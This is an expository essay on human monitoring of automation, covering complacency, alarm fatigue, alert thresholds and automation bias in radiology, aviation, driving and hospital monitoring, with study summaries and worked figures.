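Neville Moray, who studied how people supervise industrial plants, objected to the word "complacency". In *Attention and complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person who seldom checks a reliable machine may be right to do so. Attention is limited, and checking the machine takes it away from other things. The person is at fault only if they check less often than an ideal monitor would.

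A simplified example shows how seldom that might be. Suppose that faults occur at random at a rate of λ per minute, that each undetected fault costs k per minute until someone notices it, and that each check costs C in time taken from other work. If the person checks every T minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The total cost per minute is then

C/T + λkT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2C/λk). If the machine becomes four times as reliable, λ falls to a quarter of its old value and the best interval doubles. An ideal monitor should therefore look half as often.

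Even a person who checks a machine at ideal intervals will miss some faults. If the best interval between checks is 40 seconds and each fault is visible for only ten, that person will see about a quarter of the faults. Moray and Inagaki concluded that missed faults alone cannot prove complacency.

To show that people check a machine too rarely, an experimenter has to work out how often the task requires a check, given how often the machine fails, how serious a miss would be and what else the person has to do. The experimenter then has to record the checks themselves, through eye movements or mouse clicks, and show that people check less often than that. The flight simulation did not do this, but one of its results is hard to reconcile with Moray's position. A routine that is always poor gives people more reason to check than one that is poor only half of the time. If participants had allocated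 their attention ideally, those with the constantly poor routine would have been the most watchful, and they were not.

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) came closer to the required test. Its 24 participants supervised a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. Participants looked at too little of it, and those who looked at the least were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. But this standard assumes people should fully verify every diagnosis, which Moray could reasonably have disputed for an aid that is almost always right.

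The same experiment tested a remedy by letting some participants see the aid fail during training. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been warned in training that it could fail, though they still did not check everything. This fits the flight simulation, where people stayed alert when the machine's reliability changed.

Missing a rare and deadly target does so much harm that the ideal monitor may check every case. This is presumably why screening programmes ask radiologists to read every mammogram in full rather than a sample. A radiologist who looks less is departing from the programme's instruction, but whether they have also misjudged how much checking the risk warrants is a separate question.

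### Expecting help that has not yet arrived

People may also relax before a machine has done anything, if they know it will check their work. In explaining its results, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a much-discussed study of Polish endoscopists, cites a mammography experiment and reports that "physicians' detection capability decreased significantly when AI support was expected".

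They cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues on the safety-net effect, but its results are different. The participants were 52 non-experts, not physicians, who searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, once with software marks and once without.

Participants covered less of the image when they expected marks to follow, but their detection did not measurably suffer. They found significantly more of the targets that the software marked than they found of the same targets without it, and there was no significant difference for targets it left unmarked. A small loss could have escaped notice, and trained radiologists might behave differently. The experiment is still evidence that people search less when they expect help, but it does not show that they detect less, let alone that doctors do, so it cannot by itself explain a fall in polyp detection.

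### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Because real threats are rare, airports show screeners fictitious ones. Threat image projection software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which bags are affected. If the screener reports a threat, a message reveals that it was fictitious, and the screener can then view the bag's image without it. If the screener clears the bag, a message immediately reveals the miss.

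Inserting simulated threats gives screeners feedback on their misses, which they otherwise almost never get, since a screener who lets a real weapon through will probably not hear about it. It also lets the airport measure each screener's detection rate during ordinary work. In one of the studies that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes detected the same share of simulated threats as colleagues who kept to the usual 20 minutes. Real threats alone would have given the researchers almost no data for this comparison.

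It is much harder to show that inserting fictitious weapons helps screeners find more real ones. Real weapons are too rare for a comparison, and screeners who get better at finding fictitious ones may only have learned what is in the software's library. Players of the baggage game were good at finding the kinds of item they saw often and bad at finding others, which suggests that this limitation matters. In an undercover operation, screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives. This also suggests that routine insertion leaves a large problem, although testers in such operations are trying to get past the screeners.

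Inserting test threats also may not raise prevalence enough to help much. If an airport inserts a threat into one bag in 50, prevalence rises from almost zero to about 2%. Wolfe's volunteers still missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10%. To get near the low miss rates seen at 50% prevalence, the airport would have to insert a threat into every other bag, which would bring the queue to a halt.

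Laboratory attempts to fix the rare-target effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven approaches that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing up searchers, forcing people to respond more slowly and mixing common targets in with the rare ones. The only one that worked was to give people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback. Afterwards, they found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. The bursts probably lowered people's threshold for reporting a target, and the lower threshold persisted for a while when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

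This favours a few minutes of concentrated practice at the start of a shift over occasional fictitious threats spread throughout it. As far as I can judge from these experiments, fictitious threats are unlikely to do much unless they are frequent.

In breast screening, Evans and colleagues did something close to inserting known cancers into a reader's list, and they suggested making this routine as a way to audit readers. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared the approaches directly and reported that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. A hospital that already uses double reading may therefore find that such cases measure its readers' performance well but help detect few extra cancers.

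### Returning the task for ten minutes

Another remedy is to have the person do the machine's job for a while. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which control of a task shifts between person and machine during the work. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) suggests that adaptive automation could keep the benefits of automation while reducing drawbacks such as overreliance and a weaker ability to return to manual control.

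*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested it with a similar flight simulation. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel while the automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then gave it back. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The control groups left the task to the automation throughout.

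Every group detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. The benefit lasted at least through the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment.

The result is one of the more hopeful in this literature because the intervention was short and did not require a worse machine. It may have worked because participants relearned what a fault looks like, or simply because the change reminded them that the engine gauges existed. The difference matters to designers because a reminder is simpler to provide than a handover, which can also come when the pilot is already busy.

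The experiment measured attention to a running machine within a single visit, so it does not show whether periodic unaided work preserves skill over months or years. It also does not apply directly to radiology, because a reader with concurrent marks is already looking at each image. The equivalent intervention would be to hide the marks for a batch of cases and then restore them. Readers might search more widely for a while afterwards, but that is a guess.

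### Drivers and attention reminders

Partially automated cars steer and keep a safe distance, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Hazards are rare, the car handles most of them, and the driver usually has something more interesting to look at. Even without automation, drivers miss a larger share of road hazards when hazards are rare, according to research cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

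Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied recordings of 290 occasions when drivers on real roads switched off Autopilot and took over. Drivers looked at the road less before taking over than afterwards, and more at things unrelated to driving. They did not make up for this with longer looks ahead. Drivers choose when to take over, so part of the difference could come from the situation rather than the automation.

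Attention seems to fall further as people get used to the machine. In a month-long field trial, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 drivers. Those with partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the beginning. Only about half of the 20 had a car that could steer itself, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but an increase is what one would expect if people were learning that the machine rarely fails.

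Manufacturers have responded with reminders. Older systems check for slight turns of the wheel, which a driver can make while reading a message. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes and trigger a light, a sound and eventually a slowdown if the driver looks away for too long. It measures looking better than a wheel sensor does, but it cannot detect whether the driver has taken anything in.

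Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people drive on a test track in a car whose automation worked almost perfectly until it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed into the object while looking at it. Telling drivers beforehand about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either.

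These drivers apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and they realised too late that it wouldn't. They resemble the radiologists who looked at a nodule and still dismissed it. Reminders can bring a driver's glances back to the road, which helps because a driver who never sees the obstacle can't avoid it. But if a test of these reminders records only glances, those 21 drivers will count as successes.

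## How alert thresholds and false alarms shape responses

In nearly all alert systems, software computes a continuous score for each image, patient or moment and issues an alert when the score crosses a threshold. For example, a car may remind its driver to watch the road when the time since the driver last looked ahead passes a limit chosen by an engineer. The threshold is the machine's response criterion. Moving it reduces either missed targets or false alarms but increases the other, and only a better score can reduce both.

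### Why most alerts are false when targets are rare

Suppose an alert has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and five of 1,000 cases contain a target. It will flag about 4.5 of the five targets and 5% of the 995 target-free cases, or about 50. Only 4.5 of roughly 54 alerts are real, so the alert's positive predictive value is about 8%. The negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged cases that are free of targets, is 99.95%.

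An alert that is wrong 11 times out of 12 can still be informative. Before it sounds, the chance of a target is one in 200, and afterwards it is one in 12. If the scores follow the normal, equally wide distributions of signal detection theory, this machine has a d′ of about 2.9, and the same machine would perform as follows at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity and specificity | Targets flagged, of 5 | False alerts | Alerts that are real | Unflagged cases with a target |
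|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99%, 73% | 4.95 | 273 | 2% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Middle | 90%, 95% | 4.5 | 50 | 8% | 1 in 1,900 |
| High | 73%, 99% | 3.6 | 10 | 27% | 1 in 700 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes 40 false alerts and adds about one missed target. Designers usually prefer low thresholds because a missed target looks like the machine's fault. Both figures are for the machine working alone, but people respond differently to alerts that are usually false.

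### Acting on alerts and relaxing in silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Joachim Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. An ideal user would base compliance only on the alert's positive predictive value and reliance only on its negative predictive value. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

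In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they were still responding to worthless ones at the end of the experiment.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms and misses have separate effects. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for system failures. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were right in only 60% of trials. Over 80 trials with 40 failures, one of these imperfect alerts caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

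Misses affected only reliance, which is how much people trust an alert's silence to mean that nothing has failed. Students with the miss-prone alert responded to its true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alert. But they didn't rely on its silence, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms did more damage, making the alert worse than no aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, whereas students with no aid noticed the equivalent failures in 0.91 seconds. Students with the alert were also less sensitive to failures, with a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03 with no aid.

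They also did worse at the joystick task before any alert had sounded, with a tracking error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alert or none. Their alert never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard it, but their higher error suggests that they kept checking. In Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, eye tracking similarly showed that frequent false alarms drew drone pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

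One reason for caution is that the false-alarm-prone alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Someone who expects an alert within seconds, and expects nearly half of alerts to be false, has good reason to check the gauge in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because checking in advance should have made responses faster, and the responses were slower.

An experiment with less extreme alerts found the same asymmetry. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. A red or green cue appeared before each grid. The researchers measured compliance as how far a red cue lowered a student's response criterion, compared with no cue, and reliance as how far a green cue raised it.

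Compliance with red cues was the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students stopped relying on green ones, although these were still right 90% of the time. **False alarms therefore weaken both compliance and reliance, while misses mainly weaken reliance.** The students learned after every grid whether they had been right, so the popular explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses can't fully account for this difference. Perhaps people fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the machine makes them look for themselves.

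Imperfect alerts have an advantage for preserving skill, because an observer who doesn't trust the system when it is silent keeps searching. But getting practice this way hurts performance. The students with the false-alarm-prone alert neglected their other task, and the students in the digit search would have done better by just obeying the cues. Obeying the more accurate cues would have given them a d′ of 3.03, but they reached 2.05 in the first aided block and 2.39 in the second.

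### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

"Alarm fatigue" usually means that people respond slowly, or not at all, after hearing many false or irrelevant alarms. The term covers both people who have learned that an alarm is seldom real and decide to finish another job first, and people who have stopped noticing alarms.

Responding to fewer alerts can be sensible. If 8% of alerts are real, stopping other work to respond is worthwhile only when the harm a prompt response would prevent is more than about 12 times the harm done by interrupting that work. This is easily true of a possible cardiac arrest and may not be true of a slightly high breathing rate. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and a better test is whether people still respond quickly to the alarms most likely to matter. If they do, they have only changed their criterion for responding, whereas people who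 are slow to respond to everything have lost the ability to tell the alarms apart or are no longer listening.

The best field evidence comes from hospital monitoring. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) report in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* that monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists judged 88.8% of 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms to be false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the false-alarm rate for a typical patient may be quite different.

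Some alarms came from thresholds that nobody had adjusted. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the high-rate alarm was set at 130. That alarm and repeated alerts for a persistent rhythm disorder contributed to an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Very few alarms called for treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and all 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients. Five of the six died, including three who had do-not-resuscitate orders. The researchers did not test whether a slow response contributed to any of these deaths.

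Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to an earlier death, which drew press attention in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. It seems more likely that staff didn't notice the alarms than that they decided to ignore them, although people's memories of what they noticed are unreliable.

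Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and recorded 5,070 alarms. About 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. In intensive care, nurses took a median of 1.6 minutes to respond when the same patient had set off fewer than 30 alarms needing no action in the previous two hours, and 16 minutes when there had been 80 or more. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily as these alarms increased, but the slowest responses became much slower.

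These figures seem to show alarm fatigue building up within a shift. But the sample was too small to adjust for workload, and patients who set off many alarms may differ from others in ways that affect how nurses respond.

The same group's larger follow-up, reported in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), reached a different result. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, needed action. After adjustment for other factors, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They also responded faster when the child had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and when they had only one patient to look after.

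This is consistent with selective discounting and is evidence against the idea that each false alarm reduces attention a little more. A slower change is still possible. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the rest in 8.8. The more experienced nurses may have been slower because they had better judgement or because they had heard useless alarms for years. An average of 1.2 minutes could also include a few dangerous delays.

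### Alerts from newer AI systems

AI has improved many of the scores behind alerts, but the targets are still rare. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve of hits against false alarms was between 0.82 and 0.92, which is good, but the model had a low positive predictive value and produced a heavy load of alerts.

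The measured rate of false alarms also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The sepsis model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) recalculates its score throughout a hospital stay, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% went on to develop sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were true, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that looks only at the per-patient figure will underestimate how often its staff see a false alert.

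Alerts can help even when most are false. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in a Thai hospital in which AI alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Other trials have been less encouraging, and one described in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

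In a study of another sepsis system, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But as *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) points out, the study did not randomise how quickly staff responded. Staff may have confirmed alerts sooner for patients who differed in other ways, so the figure is weak evidence that faster responses reduced mortality.

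### Alerts with more than two levels

A likelihood alert shows how likely it is that an event is real. A strong score might produce a red alarm and a weaker one a yellow warning, so that people can save their fastest responses for the red alarms. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea with only four participants, who did a tracking task while monitoring a numerical display. They found that likelihood alerts could improve how participants divided their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

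Later trials have been larger. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated chemical orders while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, 30% of which were faulty. Each system tested flagged 68 of every 100 containers. With the system that gave only one kind of alarm, 43% of the flagged containers were faulty, and students acted on 38 of the 68 alerts.

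When alerts had two grades, students acted on all 16 red alarms, 88% of which were real, but on only 12 of the 52 yellow warnings. With three grades, they acted on all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings and one of 34 yellow ones. Grading the alerts reduced unnecessary repairs, but students missed about as many faulty containers as they did with ungraded alerts. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from graded alerts about air traffic in a simulated cockpit.

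The students with three grades acted on red and amber but treated yellow like green, which nearly turned their system into a simpler one. The laboratory therefore ran another experiment, adding a plain alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. This alarm would miss about seven of 30 faulty containers, while the sensitive alarm would miss one. Yet its users missed fewer faults than users of any other system because they never ignored it.

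They could not inspect the containers, and every one of them did exactly what the alarm indicated, so the result is not evidence that the stricter alarm made them better observers. A person who could see the raw image might have caught some of the faults below the threshold, or might have obeyed the alarm just as readily. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) raises the possibility that busy doctors would also accept accurate AI alerts automatically, but the doctors interviewed had not used any.

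The students couldn't look inside unflagged containers either, so these experiments do not show how graded warnings affect people's checking when no alarm sounds. A yellow warning might keep people looking at doubtful cases that a strict alarm would not flag. But if people ignore yellow, they may trust green more than they should.

### Setting the threshold for the place of use

The best threshold depends on prevalence and on what each kind of error costs. A machine should flag a case when the evidence favours a target by at least

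β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5% the first part is 199, and at 5% it is 19. If the costs are the same, a clinic where targets are ten times as common should therefore require about a tenth as much evidence.

The same alert threshold can produce a different share of false alarms in a new setting, because targets may be more or less common there. An alert with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is right 8% of the time when 0.5% of cases contain a target, 49% of the time when 5% do, and 95% of the time in a test set where half do. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) reports that about 40% to 50% of the alerts from AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans are false among unselected emergency patients. The share is lower in groups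 such as trauma patients, where more than a third may have a bleed.

Some designers instead start from the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms that can worsen after cancer treatment. When the nausea alarm was limited to 10% of treatments, 28.5% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 34.5% of cases. But with all nine alarms set this way, more than a third of treatments triggered at least one. To reduce that share to 10%, the researchers tried the same risk threshold, 41%, for every symptom. Alarms for most symptoms became more accurate, but there were none for nausea or anxiety.

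A nurse who does not know what an alarm will miss could mistake its permanent silence for good news. Whoever raises a threshold should therefore tell users what the machine will now miss. In the gauge experiment, students who knew that their alert was prone to misses searched well while it was silent, but that alert missed four failures in five. People tend to stop checking when misses are rare, as they did in the flight simulations with a steady routine.

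Field studies provide little evidence about that risk. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviewed nine studies of ways to manage alarms, such as fitting thresholds to individual patients. These mostly reduced alarms and nurses' fatigue, but the researchers rarely measured patient outcomes. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a broader review, only 4.7% of records included verified measures of workflow or process, so there is little evidence on what staff do between alerts.

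### Showing the raw signal

A display can also let people inspect the evidence behind an alert. In an earlier version of the chemical-plant experiment, some participants could open a picture of the container that showed for certain whether it was faulty. Those with a single kind of alarm checked 92% of alerts before acting and made far fewer wrong decisions than participants who couldn't check. But checking took time from their other task. With graded alerts, people checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, and processed more orders with no loss of accuracy.

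The picture was unusually easy to read, since people only had to tell whether it contained 15 or 16 marks. The gauge in Dixon and colleagues' experiment was also always visible, but reading it took mental arithmetic, and students still went along with 35% of the false alarms. Raw evidence helps people catch an alarm's errors only to the extent that they can read it, so this design depends on the perceptual skill it is supposed to preserve.

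Where the alert appears may also matter. The students in Meyer's experiment found worthless warnings especially hard to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. This favours keeping the alert separate from the signal.

An option to inspect flagged cases also does not help with cases the machine leaves unflagged. The chemical-plant researchers counted checks only after alerts. The gauge and drone experiments give better evidence of what people do when there is no alert, because the raw signal was visible throughout. In those experiments, people looked at the signal more when they distrusted the alert.

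## How wrong machine readings sway people, and whether reading first helps

People who can see the raw image may still follow a machine's wrong reading of it. They may accept a false mark, which is an error of commission, or miss a real target because the machine did not mark it, which is an error of omission.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

A British trial compared how 50 people read mammograms with and without ImageChecker, an early CADe program, and found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity. But the program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. So in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 of the trial's readers 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. It had marked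 the wrong place on 11 and nothing on the other 9.

The readers found just 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, who found 68%.

| What the program had done | Cancers found with the program | Cancers found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
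| Marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |

The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the readers without the program did nine points better even on the cancers it had marked correctly. That gap could be chance, but it may mean that those readers were already better. Subtracting it from the other gaps leaves a loss of about 16 points on unmarked cancers and only four on wrongly marked ones. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, judging by the comments of six experienced readers. Excluding those cancers, people found 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

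Readers with the program also cleared more of the unmarked normal cases, 94% against 88% for readers without it. By the signal detection formulas, these figures give a response criterion of about 1.18 with the program and 0.64 without it, and a d′ of about 0.75 with it and 1.07 without. So when the program marked nothing, the readers using it mostly wanted more evidence before recalling a woman, though they may also have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

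Some of them may have stopped searching early. Others may have noticed an abnormality but dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, as readers probably did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. That would mean they used a detection tool as a second opinion on the diagnosis.

The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked film. In the original trial, each set of 60 cases had contained only one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do so much worse. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of them thought the program's marks had been more useful than before. The experiment measured trust that readers had learned when the program was more accurate. A clinic could face the same problem if an update made its software less accurate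 and nobody noticed.

The recent experiment by Taib and colleagues also found that radiologists' median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In a trade article, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) wrote that unassisted radiologists had "a 32 percent higher sensitivity rate", but the researchers' abstract shows that the difference was 32 percentage points. In relative terms, sensitivity was 82% higher without AI, and readers with AI found 45% fewer of these cancers.

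The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. It missed 14 cancers and put false marks on 14 normal mammograms. All readers first read the cases without AI. Practice should have helped them the second time, so it cannot easily explain a fall in sensitivity. But readers could have become more reluctant to recall women between the two sessions for other reasons, and no group read the cases twice without AI to rule this out.

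The false marks did not make these readers recall more women, possibly because the software marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100 and showed the score. A score of 10 may reassure a reader who is already worried about a spot, so this was a weak test of whether false marks mislead readers. AuntMinnie reproduces a normal mammogram on which the software placed three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read unaided, but only two did with the AI.

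### Following a wrong answer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that guides what happens to the patient next. For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

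| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment behind these figures had no unaided condition, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have classified correctly alone. The figures therefore don't show that wrong advice cut accuracy from 80% to 20%, though people often cite them that way. Part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, and part could be that some images were harder than others. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong so often.

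When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists shifted towards it much more than very experienced ones (average bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2). But when it suggested too low a category, experts were as susceptible as everyone else, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*.

An experiment with an unaided baseline supports the first of these results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI. In some of these scans, the AI had mistaken a harmless anatomical variation for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63% of the time unaided but only 23% of the time with AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers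 stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible because an expert can inspect the spot the AI wrongly marked and reject it, but has no particular spot to check when the AI wrongly reports that a scan is clear.

Radiologists may also need different information about flagged and unflagged images. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, they took a system's false-alarm rate into account when it flagged a mammogram, but not when it didn't. This is roughly right. If 0.5% of images show cancer and the software flags 90% of those, raising its false-alarm rate from 5% to 50% lowers the chance that a flagged image shows cancer from about 8% to 0.9%. The chance that an unflagged image shows cancer only doubles, to about one in 1,000. To judge an unflagged image, a reader mainly needs to know how many cancers the software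 misses.

### Losses hidden by an average

The British trial found no average effect, but the software could still have influenced readers' decisions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided, and each reader's ability by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that someone guessing would score zero and a perfect reader one. They estimated how the software's marks changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a woman with a cancer of a given difficulty.

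With the program, the 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, a gain of about 32 detections. The six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers, a loss of about 13 detections.

The loss is less certain than the precise figure makes it seem, because it rests on about 90 decisions and the researchers chose where to divide readers and cancers after seeing the pattern. People selected for high unaided scores also tend to do worse on a second test, with or without help. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because readers' ability scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity.

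The program had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones. A good reader gains little from marks on obvious cancers, and can wrongly dismiss a difficult cancer they had already found because the program didn't mark it.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

An aid can make people worse at finding the targets it misses and still help them find more overall. *The figures in this illustration are invented.* A machine flags 85% of cancers. With its help, a reader's sensitivity rises from 80% to 92% on flagged cancers and falls from 60% to 45% on unflagged ones. In 1,000 patients with cancer, the results would be:

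| | Flagged cancers (850) | Unflagged cancers (150) | All cancers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found unaided | 680 | 90 | 770 (77%) |
| Found with the machine | 782 | about 68 | about 850 (85%) |
| Change | +102 | about −22 | about +80 |

If the machine flags a share *f* of cancers, overall sensitivity changes by 12*f* − 15(1 − *f*) percentage points. The aid raises sensitivity if it flags more than about 56% of cancers. If readers lost 32 points on unflagged cancers, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the aid would have to flag more than 73%.

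This is why test sets with many machine errors can mislead. The AI had marked 65% of the cancers in that experiment, and ImageChecker had correctly marked a third of the cancers in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. Such sets can measure how much each kind of error worsens people's readings, but they do not show whether the aid does more harm than good in a clinic, where errors are less common.

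The size of the loss probably depends on the machine's accuracy, although the illustration treats it as fixed. More accurate AI tends to make people readier to accept its suggestions, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, so an improved machine may miss fewer cancers but make readers more likely to overlook the ones it does miss. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and how dangerous each cancer is. If the cancers lost are faster-growing than those gained, patients could be worse off despite the higher sensitivity.

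Studies with a more ordinary mix of cases mostly find a benefit. The same review describes an international study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate scans. With AI, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, so the gain in sensitivity did not come just from recalling more people. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which 60 general radiologists using AI detected cancer at a similar rate to breast specialists.

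### The Swedish screening trial

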